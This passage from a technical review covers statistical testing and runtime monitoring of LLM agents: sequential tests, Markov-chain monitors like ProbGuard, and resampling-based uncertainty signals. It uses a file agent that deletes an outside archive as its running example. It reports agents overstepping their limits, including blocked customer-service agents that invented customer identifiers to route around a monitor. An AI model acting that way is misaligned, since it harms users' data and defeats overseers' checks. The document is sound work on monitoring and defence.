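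No test can reliably separate a violation probability just below the limit from one just above it. The tester therefore chooses an *indifference region*, a band around the limit $\theta$ in which either answer is acceptable. It runs from $p_0 = \theta - w$ to $p_1 = \theta + w$. The tester also chooses two error rates: $\alpha$, the chance of failing an agent at or below $p_0$, and $\beta$, the chance of passing one at or above $p_1$. After $m$ runs with $d$ violations, the test computes how much more probable these results are at the top of the band than at the bottom:

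$$\Lambda = \frac{p_1^{\,d}\,(1-p_1)^{m-d}}{p_0^{\,d}\,(1-p_0)^{m-d}}.$$

The agent fails as soon as $\Lambda \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and passes as soon as $\Lambda \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$. Between these thresholds, another run is needed. (The two conditions are swapped in Younes and Simmons's paper but correct in the later one.) The bounds are approximate, so if both error rates are set to 5%, either could actually be as high as 5.3%, although their sum can't exceed 10%.

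With a limit of 1%, a band from 0.5% to 1.5%, and error rates of 5%, the agent fails when $\Lambda$ reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. Each clean run multiplies $\Lambda$ by about 0.99 and each violation triples it, so about 109 clean runs offset one violation. An agent with no violations passes after 292 runs, while three violations in the first 37 runs are enough to fail. The file agent, with a violation rate of 3%, would fail after roughly 130 runs and would empty about four archives in that time, which is a good reason to test it on copies.

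Younes and colleagues' formulas for the average number of runs give the following values for this test and for one with a band half as wide.

| True violation probability | Band 0.5% to 1.5% | Band 0.75% to 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 292 | 583 |
| Bottom edge of the band | 581 | 2,243 |
| Close to the limit, where the test is slowest | 781 | 3,360 |
| Top edge of the band | 406 | 1,896 |

With the wider band, a fixed-length test with the same error rates would take a little over 1,000 runs. At the two edges of the band, no test with those error rates takes fewer runs on average than Wald's.

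Halving the band roughly quadruples the number of runs needed when the agent's violation rate is near the limit, but only doubles it for an agent that never breaks the rule. The logarithm of $\Lambda$ starts at 0 and moves up with each violation and down with each clean run until it reaches a barrier at $+2.94$ or $-2.94$. Halving the band leaves the barriers in place but makes each step about half as long. If every run is clean, every step is downward, so it takes twice as many steps to reach the barrier. Near the limit, the upward and downward steps cancel on average, so after $n$ steps the logarithm is typically only about $\sqrt n$ step lengths from 0. With steps half as long, it needs four times as many to reach a barrier.

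The formula for the slowest case has the same square in it. When the two error rates are equal and the band is narrow compared with the limit, it comes to about

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{4w^2}\left(\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2.$$

The error rates affect the number of runs much less than the band does. Younes and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles the number of runs when the true chance of a violation is outside the band and roughly quadruples it when the chance is inside.

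The method therefore needs few runs for agents that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and many for borderline ones. It has no fixed upper limit on the number of runs, but Younes and Simmons mention that a tester can stop the test at a chosen maximum. Wald showed how to choose that maximum so that the error rates hardly change.

### What a run costs

These numbers of runs are small for a conventional simulation, but not for one that uses a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference using a modified version of Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid and each simulated individual moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. In the original, a line of code compares the groups. In the modified version, one individual out of roughly 320 instead gives a local language model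 a list of sentences such as "Sky is beautiful" and asks it to count the similar neighbours.

Both versions needed 20 simulations of 60 steps. The original took about 2 seconds in total. The version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, because it made 61 model calls per simulation at about 7.3 seconds each. The results were statistically indistinguishable.

Twenty simulations are far fewer than any number above, because Blando and colleagues were estimating something much easier than a violation probability. Their target was the average share of individuals content with their neighbours, which hardly varied between simulations. A violation either happens or doesn't, so each run carries less information. For an interval of the same width, Hoeffding's inequality asks for 738 runs. At 446 seconds per simulation, that would take almost four days on the same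 machine. The 299 clean runs would take 37 hours, and the 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 would take 95 days. (Their tool, MultiVeStA, is also on Budde and colleagues' list of those whose default stopping rule is unsound.)

The runs are independent, so they can be split across machines. Hérault and colleagues found that doubling the number of computers halved the time. Adding computers does not reduce the total cost, but large numbers of runs are still feasible before deployment. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents 60,000 times to study how much benchmark scores vary.

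Some runs never finish. Blando and colleagues tried out four models beforehand, and the two smallest sometimes got stuck while generating. Leaving out unfinished runs could bias the count of violations, since the situations that make an agent hang may also be the ones in which it does damage. The cautious choice is to set a time limit and count every unfinished run as a violation.

### Rare violations

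Plain sampling becomes impractical for very small probabilities. Ruling out a violation probability of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Using too few runs can give misleading results. In an example from Budde and colleagues, most of an average comes from one very large outcome with a probability of about one in a thousand. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time, which is about how often 500 runs include that outcome.

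*Importance sampling* makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that change. For example, a more careful file agent might open the link in only 6 runs out of 10,000 and empty the archive in half of those, so that $p$ is 0.0003. The tester changes the simulation so that the agent opens the link in half of all runs. The agent now opens it $0.5/0.0006$ times as often, so each deletion counts as only $0.0006/0.5 = 0.0012$ of a violation. About a quarter of the runs now end in a deletion, and the estimate averages $0.25 \times 0.0012 = 0.0003$, which equals $p$. A thousand of these runs give as precise an estimate as 1.1 million ordinary ones.

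This works well when the rare step is a single number in a simulator. With a language-model agent, the tester has to know how probable the agent's choices were under both the original and the altered policy. That is possible with an open model, but a commercial service may not reveal the probabilities. The correction weight for a whole run is a product over every token that the change affected, often thousands, so a few runs with huge weights can determine the estimate. If the agent has a second way to reach the archive and hardly ever takes it in the altered simulation, the estimate will look precise but be too low, and no statistic will reveal the error.

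The tester can avoid the weights by splitting the run into stages. The tester first estimates how often the agent reaches the archive, then restarts it from saved copies of that moment to estimate how often it deletes the files. The violation probability is the product of the two. Splitting helps when a violation takes several steps that are each moderately unlikely. It helps little with the careful file agent, because opening the link is almost as rare as the deletion.

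### The simulator and the real store

The confidence level covers only the luck of the draw. If $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the violation probability in the test environment and $p_{\text{real}}$ the one in deployment, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + |p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{sim}}|,$$

and extra runs narrow down only the first term on the right. If the test copy of the store doesn't contain the link, the agent can tidy it a million times without a violation, and the tester will have learned nothing about the archive.

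For agents, the second term can be large. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a full test usually needs a deployed or nearly deployed environment with realistic user input, and a way to check side effects such as changed files and database entries. They also observe that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Statistical model checking can determine how many runs to do, but someone must first decide which situations to draw them from. Running the agent 299 times on one folder bounds the violation probability for that folder only. A bound for the whole store requires 299 folders drawn at random from those the agent will actually encounter, and because it applies to the average across folders, it can hide one very dangerous folder. A new model version or a changed prompt creates a new policy, so earlier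 runs no longer count towards the total.

Testers who use records of real deployments don't need a simulator, but they are limited to the records that exist. According to *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, such records still permit conclusions about the system, but testers who can generate runs on demand should prefer Younes and Simmons's approach because it gives full control over the probability of a wrong answer.

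### Simulating forward from the current state

Everything so far concerns the whole-run probability $p$, which a tester can estimate before deployment. A monitor needs $p_t$, the risk that remains in the current run. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) explains that a system may be certified safe in 99% of its runs while the current run is among the other 1%. In one of the paper's examples, the system meets its specification in half of all runs, but after watching the first 100 time steps of a run, a predictor can predict with more confidence whether that run will meet it.

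The same sampling methods apply if the simulation starts from the current state. PRISM has a built-in simulator for this kind of sampling, and its *Statistical Model Checking* manual page explains that runs can start from any state the user chooses. For the file agent, the monitor would copy the store and the agent's context, run the agent many times from that copy, and count how many runs empty the copied archive.

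The monitor can need few runs because it only has to determine whether the risk is above its switching threshold of 0.3, whereas the tester before deployment was looking for a probability of 1% or less. With a band from 0.2 to 0.4 and error rates of 5%, Wald's test clears the agent after 11 clean continuations in a row and stops it after five deletions in a row. Once the agent is in the archive, where the true risk is 0.5, the test takes about 15 continuations on average. When the risk is close to the threshold, it takes about 43, or about 180 if the band is half as wide.

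Whether the agent can wait that long depends on the length of a continuation. From the archive, a run lasts another 2.5 steps on average. If every step takes one model call of 7.3 seconds, as in Blando and colleagues' simulations, 15 continuations take between four and five minutes in sequence. In parallel, they take only as long as the slowest one. Either delay is tolerable for an agent tidying files but too long for one steering a car, which would need a simulator that contains no language model and runs much faster than real time. A Markov chain learned from past runs would be fast enough, but it would introduce errors of its own.

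The monitor can copy a file store, but it can only predict what the store's other users or an outside bank will do next, so continuations can also differ from reality. The test's error rates apply to a single use. If the monitor repeats the test before every action, the chance of at least one error grows, a problem that e-processes address. The test also might not finish before the agent has to act, so the monitor needs a maximum number of continuations and a rule for undecided cases. Stopping the agent in those cases is the safer rule, but most of the false alarms it causes occur when the risk is just under the threshold.

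## Can a model learned from past runs predict the current one?

Rerunning an agent from its current state to estimate risk can take minutes per estimate. With a Markov chain built beforehand from past runs, a monitor can look up the current state's risk in a table within milliseconds. That risk is an average over earlier runs that looked the same at this point. Its accuracy depends on what counts as "the same" and on how many such runs there were.

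In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) built a monitor of this kind, which they have since renamed ProbGuard. They tested it on simulated household robots and self-driving cars.

### From runs to a Markov chain

ProbGuard describes each moment of a run with a few *predicates*, statements that are either true or false. For the rule "never run the microwave with a fork in it", the predicates are "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of true and false values is one state of the chain, so $k$ predicates give at most $2^k$ states. The states contain no other information about the moment.

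Wang and Sun take the predicates from the safety rule itself, which gives early warning when the rule has several parts that come true at different times. In their microwave example, the risk is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside, two steps before the violation. But the file agent's rule has only one part, the deletion of an outside file, so a chain built from that rule alone would put the risk at about 3% right up to the deletion. To get an earlier warning, the designer has to anticipate that the archive matters and add the predicate "the agent is in the archive". *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose the states from recorded runs, and it lists runtime monitoring among the uses of the resulting chains.

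Suppose a designer has 30 recorded runs of the file agent. Two of them opened the link, and one of those two emptied the archive. The designer counts how often each state followed each other state:

| Current state | Tidying next | In archive next | Deleted next | Finished next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 30 | 2 | impossible | 28 |
| In archive | impossible | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimate of each probability, but any transition missing from the 30 runs then gets a probability of zero. ProbGuard avoids this with *Laplace smoothing*, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the designer has marked as possible:

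$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the total number of moves from state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of possible next states. The probability of moving from tidying to the archive becomes 3/63, and the probability of moving from the archive to a deletion becomes 2/8.

The next step is *probabilistic model checking*, for which ProbGuard uses PRISM. It computes the risk in each state as before, with the learned probabilities in place of the true ones:

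$$v_A = \tfrac{2}{8} + \tfrac{4}{8}\,v_A \;\Rightarrow\; v_A = 0.5, \qquad v_T = \tfrac{31}{63}\,v_T + \tfrac{3}{63}\,v_A \;\Rightarrow\; v_T \approx 0.047.$$

The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.95 while the agent is tidying and 0.5 in the archive. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a higher $\theta$ is stricter. With $\theta = 0.7$, equivalent to a risk threshold of 0.3, it intervenes in the archive but not during tidying. It can either halt the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt and leave the decision to the agent. The warning names the rule, the current state and the transition that makes the state risky.

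In the household tests, PRISM took 430 milliseconds per estimate. Storing the estimates in advance cut this to under 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states.

The estimate for the archive is based on only two visits. If both runs had left the files intact, the smoothed risk would be 0.25, and the monitor would let the agent continue. Given the agent's true probabilities, about 10% of 30-run batches lead to this kind of mistake. Without smoothing, about 42% would, including the 16% in which no run opens the link. Smoothing helps because it pulls the estimated risk in rarely visited states towards one half, but this also means the monitor would stop the agent at a harmless link until at least two recorded runs had opened it.

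### Safety and completion in household tasks

The household agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Wang and Sun learned a chain for each task from 30 runs.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% |
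| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule cut unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also cut completed runs from 59.38% to 10.42%. The two figures without a monitor add up to 100%, so each run apparently counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, the strict rule let only 13% of runs reach either outcome. Letting through a random 13% would have reduced unsafe runs to 5.3% without a model. The chain's rate was half that, so it did better than chance, but most of the improvement came from stopping so many runs.

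Warnings seem to be the better trade-off here. With warnings, 14.07% of runs were unsafe, more than with strict halting, but the completion rate fell only to 47.74%, from 59.38% without a monitor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but that is 47.74 divided by 59.38, the rate as a share of the unmonitored one.

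### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

For the driving tests, Wang and Sun used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. Several of the traffic rules have deadlines, such as the rule that the car must move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. A Markov chain keeps no record of when the light changed, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and counts a violation when it runs out.

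ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios, at every threshold $\theta$. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, at $\theta = 0.7$. But when Wang and Sun ran the monitor on safe drives, it flagged 0% of scenarios at $\theta = 0.3$, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The warnings at 0.7 therefore didn't distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones, however early they came.

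At $\theta = 0.3$, where there were no false alarms, the warning for the same collision still came 12.57 seconds ahead. The other warnings at that setting came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Computing an estimate took about a tenth of a second in these tests, so the shortest warning would have arrived too late to use.

Wang and Sun attribute the false alarms to the strict thresholds and to estimation error. The choice of training runs may also contribute, because Wang and Sun learned the chains from scenarios selected for producing violations. A state that is harmless in ordinary traffic could therefore look dangerous in the chain.

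Wang and Sun also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that tracks a safety margin. They object that margins are measured in different units, such as metres and kilometres per hour, so a threshold that suits one rule may be useless for another, while a probability means the same thing for every rule. That does make probabilities more convenient, but the results don't settle which method predicts better. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard at $\theta = 0.3$ in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. Wang and Sun measured false alarms only for ProbGuard, so the two monitors can't be compared at equal false-alarm rates.

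### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a theorem. If $p$ is the true probability of a violation and $\hat p$ is the one computed from the learned chain, then with enough runs

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wang and Sun calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 530 and 100,000 runs for a household task and between 185 and 1,016 for a driving scenario. They used 30 for each, and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it. In one left-turn scenario, the chain put the collision risk at 47% for a slow car with nobody ahead and at 57% for a slow car with a priority vehicle ahead. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs leave an error of up to 25 percentage points, so that difference could easily be chance.

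The requirement can be so large because small errors in a chain's transition probabilities can cause large errors in its predictions. Suppose a state repeats with probability 0.998 and otherwise leads to "crash" or "clear", with probability 0.001 each. The risk of eventually reaching "crash" is then 0.5. If a designer instead estimates the probability of moving to "crash" at 0.0005 and to "clear" at 0.0015, the predicted risk is 0.25. An error of 0.0005 in each of these two probabilities produces an error of 0.25 in the predicted risk, which is 500 times as large.

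Wang and Sun put the largest possible factor at up to 481 for the household chains and between 10 million and 100 million for the driving chains, where the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. The required number of observations grows with the square of the factor, so the driving chains would need far too many. For those chains, they return to plain counts without smoothing and accept a narrower guarantee.

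That narrower guarantee covers the risk at the start of a run, but not the risk from later states, which a monitor needs to estimate. With plain counts, the chain's estimate of the starting risk is the share of recorded runs that contained a violation, which a tester could find by counting. In the file agent's table, it is 1/30.

Even unlimited data would not fix a bad choice of states. Suppose the archive contains a notice that its files belong to another team. Agents that read the notice always leave, agents that miss it always delete the files, and half of all visits are by agents that read it. A chain with a single "in archive" state gives every visit a risk of 0.5, and a million more runs would only make that estimate more precise. If the state also included the predicate "has read the notice", the risk would be 0 when the predicate is true and 1 when it is false. The Markov assumption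 fails here because the future depends on something in the past that the state leaves out. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their bound does not cover this kind of error.

The list of possible transitions can also be wrong. The file agent's chain marks deletion during tidying as impossible, so smoothing leaves its probability at zero. But a script that the agent writes while tidying could delete a file.

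### What the probabilities describe at temperature zero

Wang and Sun justify a random model partly by noting that language models sample their tokens. But they ran the household agent at temperature zero, so only the server and the environment could add randomness. The rest of the variation in a chain can come from differences between runs that the predicates don't record.

A 34% risk with the fork in the microwave could mean two things. The robot's next actions might be random, so that it would switch the microwave on in about a third of attempts from this exact situation. Or the instructions and history in its context might already almost settle what it does next, and about a third of the recorded histories were ones that lead it to switch the microwave on. A monitor that sees only the predicates will raise the same share of false alarms in both cases, but reading more of the context can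 improve it only in the second. Running the robot repeatedly from a copy of its exact context would show which explanation is right.

A monitor's own interventions can also make its model inaccurate. ProbGuard learns its chains before deployment and doesn't update them. After it adds a warning to the prompt, the agent may behave differently, but the next risk estimate still applies to an agent that has received no warning. If the warning worked, that estimate will be too high.

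### Learning while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the model while the agent runs. It records each tool call, adjusts the estimated probabilities and periodically rechecks a list of properties with the model checker Storm. It also uses a different model, a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choice of action $a$ from the uncertain result of that action, $P(s' \mid s, a)$. For example, a coding agent chooses to run the tests, and the model gives the probability that they pass.

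A Markov decision process leaves open how the agent chooses, so the model checker computes the best or worst case over all the ways it could choose. For the file agent, the maximum probability of a deletion is 1 from the first step, since the agent could open the link and delete everything. In a Markov chain, the probability is 3%, because the chain includes how rarely the agent does this. The worst case is the safer figure if the agent might stop behaving as it did in the past, but a monitor that acted on it here would never let the agent start.

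The same feature makes the estimates too optimistic in Koohestani's example, RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Koohestani proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict whether a fix is likely. But this maximum is calculated as if the agent always picked the better option, so it is only an upper limit. The minimum expected number of steps is more useful as an alarm, because an agent that would need very many steps even with the best choices is probably stuck in a loop.

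Online learning keeps the model current, but the monitor's interventions distort the data the model learns from. If the monitor halts every run that enters the archive, it collects no data on what those runs would have done, so an early overestimate of the risk may never be corrected. AgentGuard is a proof of concept whose states developers define by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of violations prevented or false alarms.

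### Safety rules that include a probability

Dantas and colleagues argue that safety rules for random agents should contain probabilities. For example, the rule "the agent never reads data before logging in" would become "the probability that the agent reads data before logging in is below 0.01". Logics for writing such rules already exist, and model checkers can test the rules against a learned chain. Of the 38 studies in the survey, only the one on ProbGuard takes a probabilistic approach.

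There is a strong case for limiting the probability of harm when the only evidence is a sample of runs, because a sample can support "less than 1%" but not "never". The designer still has to specify where in the run the limit applies. With a limit of 5%, the file agent complies at the start, where its risk is 3%, but breaks the rule in the archive, where its risk is 50%. Enforcing the limit in every state would stop the 6% of runs that open the link, half of which would have done no harm.

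Dantas and colleagues also argue that probabilistic monitors avoid a problem with blocking because they warn instead. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they kept trying other routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. ProbGuard's results only partly support the argument for warnings, since one run in seven still ended unsafely with them. No study in the survey compares the two approaches on the same tasks. The survey rates the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "very low" because it comes from a single study.

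Dantas and colleagues suggest combining the two, using hard blocks for severe violations that a monitor can identify with high certainty. The file agent would then have a path check on plain delete commands and a probability limit for scripts.

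## What does drawing the agent's next action several times reveal?

A Markov chain learned from past runs gives an average risk over every situation that looked the same. A monitor can learn about the agent's current situation by *resampling*, which means drawing the next action from the agent's own model several times without executing any of the draws. Resampling shows how much the agent's choices vary in this context, but not whether they are good.

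### From ten draws to three numbers

The monitor first freezes the context, meaning everything the model reads before it chooses: the instructions, the history and the results of earlier commands. It then sends that context to the model $n$ times and holds back the commands that the model returns. Draws with the same effect go into one group. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the draws, its share is $\hat p_g = n_g/n$, and the monitor can compute

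$$\text{unsafe share} = \sum_{g\ \text{unsafe}} \hat p_g, \qquad \text{agreement rate} = \max_g \hat p_g, \qquad H = -\sum_g \hat p_g \ln \hat p_g.$$

$H$ is the *entropy* over the groups. It is 0 when all draws agree, and for ten draws its maximum is 2.30, when all ten differ.

Suppose the file agent has just entered the archive, where it looks around further with probability 0.6, deletes the files with probability 0.2 and leaves with probability 0.2. A typical set of ten draws has six that look around, two that delete and two that leave. The unsafe share is 0.2, the agreement rate 0.6 and the entropy 0.95. (Ten draws are not many. Even if none of them deleted anything, the chance of a deletion could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.)

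Unlike agreement and entropy, the unsafe share depends on the safety rule. Nine deletions and one harmless command have the same entropy as nine harmless commands and one deletion, so a monitor that can recognise a deletion should use the unsafe share. Agreement and entropy are useful when the monitor can't judge an action, such as running a long script, because disagreement between the draws may then be the only warning.

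The draws also have to come from the policy that is actually running. If the agent runs at temperature 0 and the monitor samples at temperature 1, the monitor measures the unsafe share for a more random agent. The monitor can also accidentally sample from a less random one. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, set Gemini 3 Pro to a temperature of 0.7 and got identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature until a second sampling setting was changed too. If the agent reasons before it acts, each draw should start before the reasoning, because once the model has written "the archive is clutter, so I will delete it", nearly every draw will be a deletion.

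### Grouping actions by effect

Comparing commands by their text can separate actions that have the same effect and group actions that have different effects. For example, `rm -r archive` and `rm -rf ./archive/` delete the same files despite their different wording. Changing `rm -r archive` to `rm -r archive2` adds only one character, but the command then deletes different files. If the ten draws above were all worded differently, matching by text would give an entropy of 2.30 instead of 0.95.

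Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed the same problem for question answering in 2023 with *semantic entropy*. They grouped answers that imply each other, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", using a separate language model to check for implication, and then computed the entropy over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues used the method in a 2024 *Nature* paper to detect invented answers.

Semantic entropy doesn't carry over directly to tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on requests that each need one or more function calls, with ten draws per request at temperature 1. Grouping the draws by implication did substantially worse than matching their exact text. Parsing each call, and treating two calls as equal if they name the same function with the same arguments in any order, worked better. The gain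 was small, with parsing raising the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on the four main task types combined. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Parsing still treats two paths to the same folder as different. For the file agent, the natural way to group commands is by the files each would remove, which ordinary code can often work out. Where code can't do this, researchers use another language model. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) use one to merge equivalent web actions before counting them. A language model can group the same draws differently from one evaluation to the next.

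### Unanimous and wrong

Now suppose the folder contains an outdated note saying that the archive is obsolete. The agent relies on the note, and all ten draws delete the archive. The agreement rate is 1 and the entropy is 0. A monitor that recognises the deletion gets an unsafe share of 1, but it would have caught the error from the first draw. If the agent instead proposes a script that the monitor can't interpret, the monitor can use only the agreement between draws, and ten matching draws are the most reassuring result possible. A hundred draws would match too, because each starts from a context that contains the note.

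*Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares a model's answer only with other answers the model might have given, not with the facts. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects error detection on trivia and science questions. It calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random draws all mean the same as that answer. Across four models, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The AUROC can fall below chance (0.5) because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while correct answers sometimes have a little. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, but far fewer of the other errors.

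Reasoning before answering seems to add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

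These questions had a single answer, but tool calls may be worse in this respect. Ye and colleagues found that models gave the tokens of a function call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in question answering, and that ten draws formed 3.4 groups for function calls and 6.4 for question answering. In one example, a call about a Rodin sculpture included a year that didn't belong there, and every draw repeated the mistake. The model had given the token "year" a slightly lower probability than its neighbours, which counting draws would not reveal. This may be why a simpler score, the total log-probability of a single call, reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the same tasks. That score needs no extra draws, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

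An error can also become harder to detect as the run continues. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that a confidently wrong action can return a misleading result that makes the agent look more certain at the next step.

### Which signals predict failure, and when

Most of the evidence on agents concerns failed tasks rather than broken safety rules. An agent can fail a task without doing harm, or complete one after emptying the archive, so the figures below are only a rough guide to how well these signals would predict violations.

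Lee and colleagues drew several candidate actions at every step of web tasks. The candidates had higher entropy in failed runs than in successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. Mehta compared whole runs, with four models answering 200 questions ten times each by searching a fixed set of documents. Agreement between runs on the second action barely predicted whether the majority answer would be right, while agreement over complete runs predicted this better.

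That result weakens a suggestion in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) to compare only an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run. The paper found that 60% of first divergences between repeated runs came within those two calls. The comparison would catch much of the variation, but runs can diverge early because the task allows several good approaches. The paper also found that task ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

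*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked several signals through long research tasks, including the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated at each step. The study used five open models and three benchmarks, with eight runs per task. None of the signals was much use halfway through a task.

| Signal | When it is available | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the second action, Mehta | After step 2 of ten runs | 0.49–0.60 |
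| Best agreement measure for each model, Mehta | After ten complete runs | 0.62–0.78 |
| Stated confidence, *Last Step Matters* | Halfway through one run | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence, *Last Step Matters* | At the end of one run | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy of final answers, *Last Step Matters* | After eight complete runs | 0.78–0.84 |

*Last Step Matters* attributes this to research agents repeatedly changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of plan, with an average of 8.5 changes per run, so doubts about an abandoned search had little to do with the final answer. Commands that alter files are harder to abandon. On a set of command-line tasks, stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. The file agent's work is closer to these command-line tasks, which is mildly encouraging.

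However, stated confidence is not reliable everywhere. When Mehta asked three models to rate their own answers after each run, the ratings scored only 0.48 to 0.55, well below the score for agreement between runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The models, tasks and ways of asking all differed, so a designer can't assume that either result will hold for a new agent.

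A score can also predict that a run will fail without showing when to step in. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 recorded runs and tried four kinds of advice or correction at every step but the last. They made one intervention at a time and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On one benchmark, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within a failing run, every score was poor at ranking the steps by how much an intervention there would help. Advice prompted by a false alarm can also damage a good run. Intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered its average score by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

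*From Uncertainty to Action* left out every score that needs repeated draws because of the computation they require at each step. For Lee and colleagues' web agent, going from one draw per step to ten raised average token use per task from 96,000 to 920,000. Most of those tokens are input, since the agent rereads the same web page for each draw. The draws can run in parallel, though. The software agent in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) generates 16 candidates per step in a single batch.

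### One action or a whole continuation

Drawing only the next action can miss a risk that lies two steps ahead. Suppose the agent has found the link and all ten draws open it and list the archive. Listing files is harmless, so the unsafe share is 0 and the agreement rate is 1, yet half of the runs that continue from there empty the archive. To detect this, the monitor has to simulate later steps in a copy of the store, as in statistical model checking. Even when the agent is already inside the archive, draws of the next action capture only the 0.20 risk of that step, not the 0.5 risk of the whole run.

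Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, turn this into a measure of disagreement. They start two independent continuations from the same context $s$ and add up how much their actions differ:

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right].$$

Here $d$ is 0 for equivalent actions, 1 for contradictory ones and 0.5 for unclear cases. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and gives later steps less weight. If $U$ is below ¼, one group of equivalent actions has a probability of at least $1-2U$ at the next step. For example, a $U$ of 0.1 means at least 80% of draws fall into one group. The ten draws that all list the archive show that the converse doesn't hold.

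Abichandani and colleagues train a small network to predict $U$ from the context, so that a monitor could get a score without drawing any actions, but the training still needs many paired runs. $U$ also measures disagreement, not harm. When they used the score to train an agent to be more consistent, its results became less variable, but its average progress on one task fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

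Continuations also need a safe place to run. If the next command sends an email or pays an invoice, executing it in a continuation does what the monitor was meant to prevent. Even reversible commands are a problem if the continuations share one store. After the first has emptied the archive, the second finds nothing to delete and counts as safe. Mehta notes that this shared state breaks the independence the statistics assume. Each continuation therefore needs a fresh copy of whatever it acts on, which is possible for a folder or a test database but not for a live website or another company's service.

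A partial solution is to stop each continuation just before its first irreversible action. This is enough if the monitor can recognise the violation from the proposed action, such as a payment to a blocked account, but not if the harm depends on how the outside world responds.

### Choosing which draw to execute

Executing the best of several draws changes the agent's policy. For the archive example, the table compares three ways of choosing which action to execute when the system makes five draws at every step. The comparison assumes that the check recognises every deletion and that the majority vote breaks ties at random.

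| Executed action | Chance of deletion at this step | Chance of deletion before the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| First draw | 20% | 50% |
| Most common draw | 12% | 50% |
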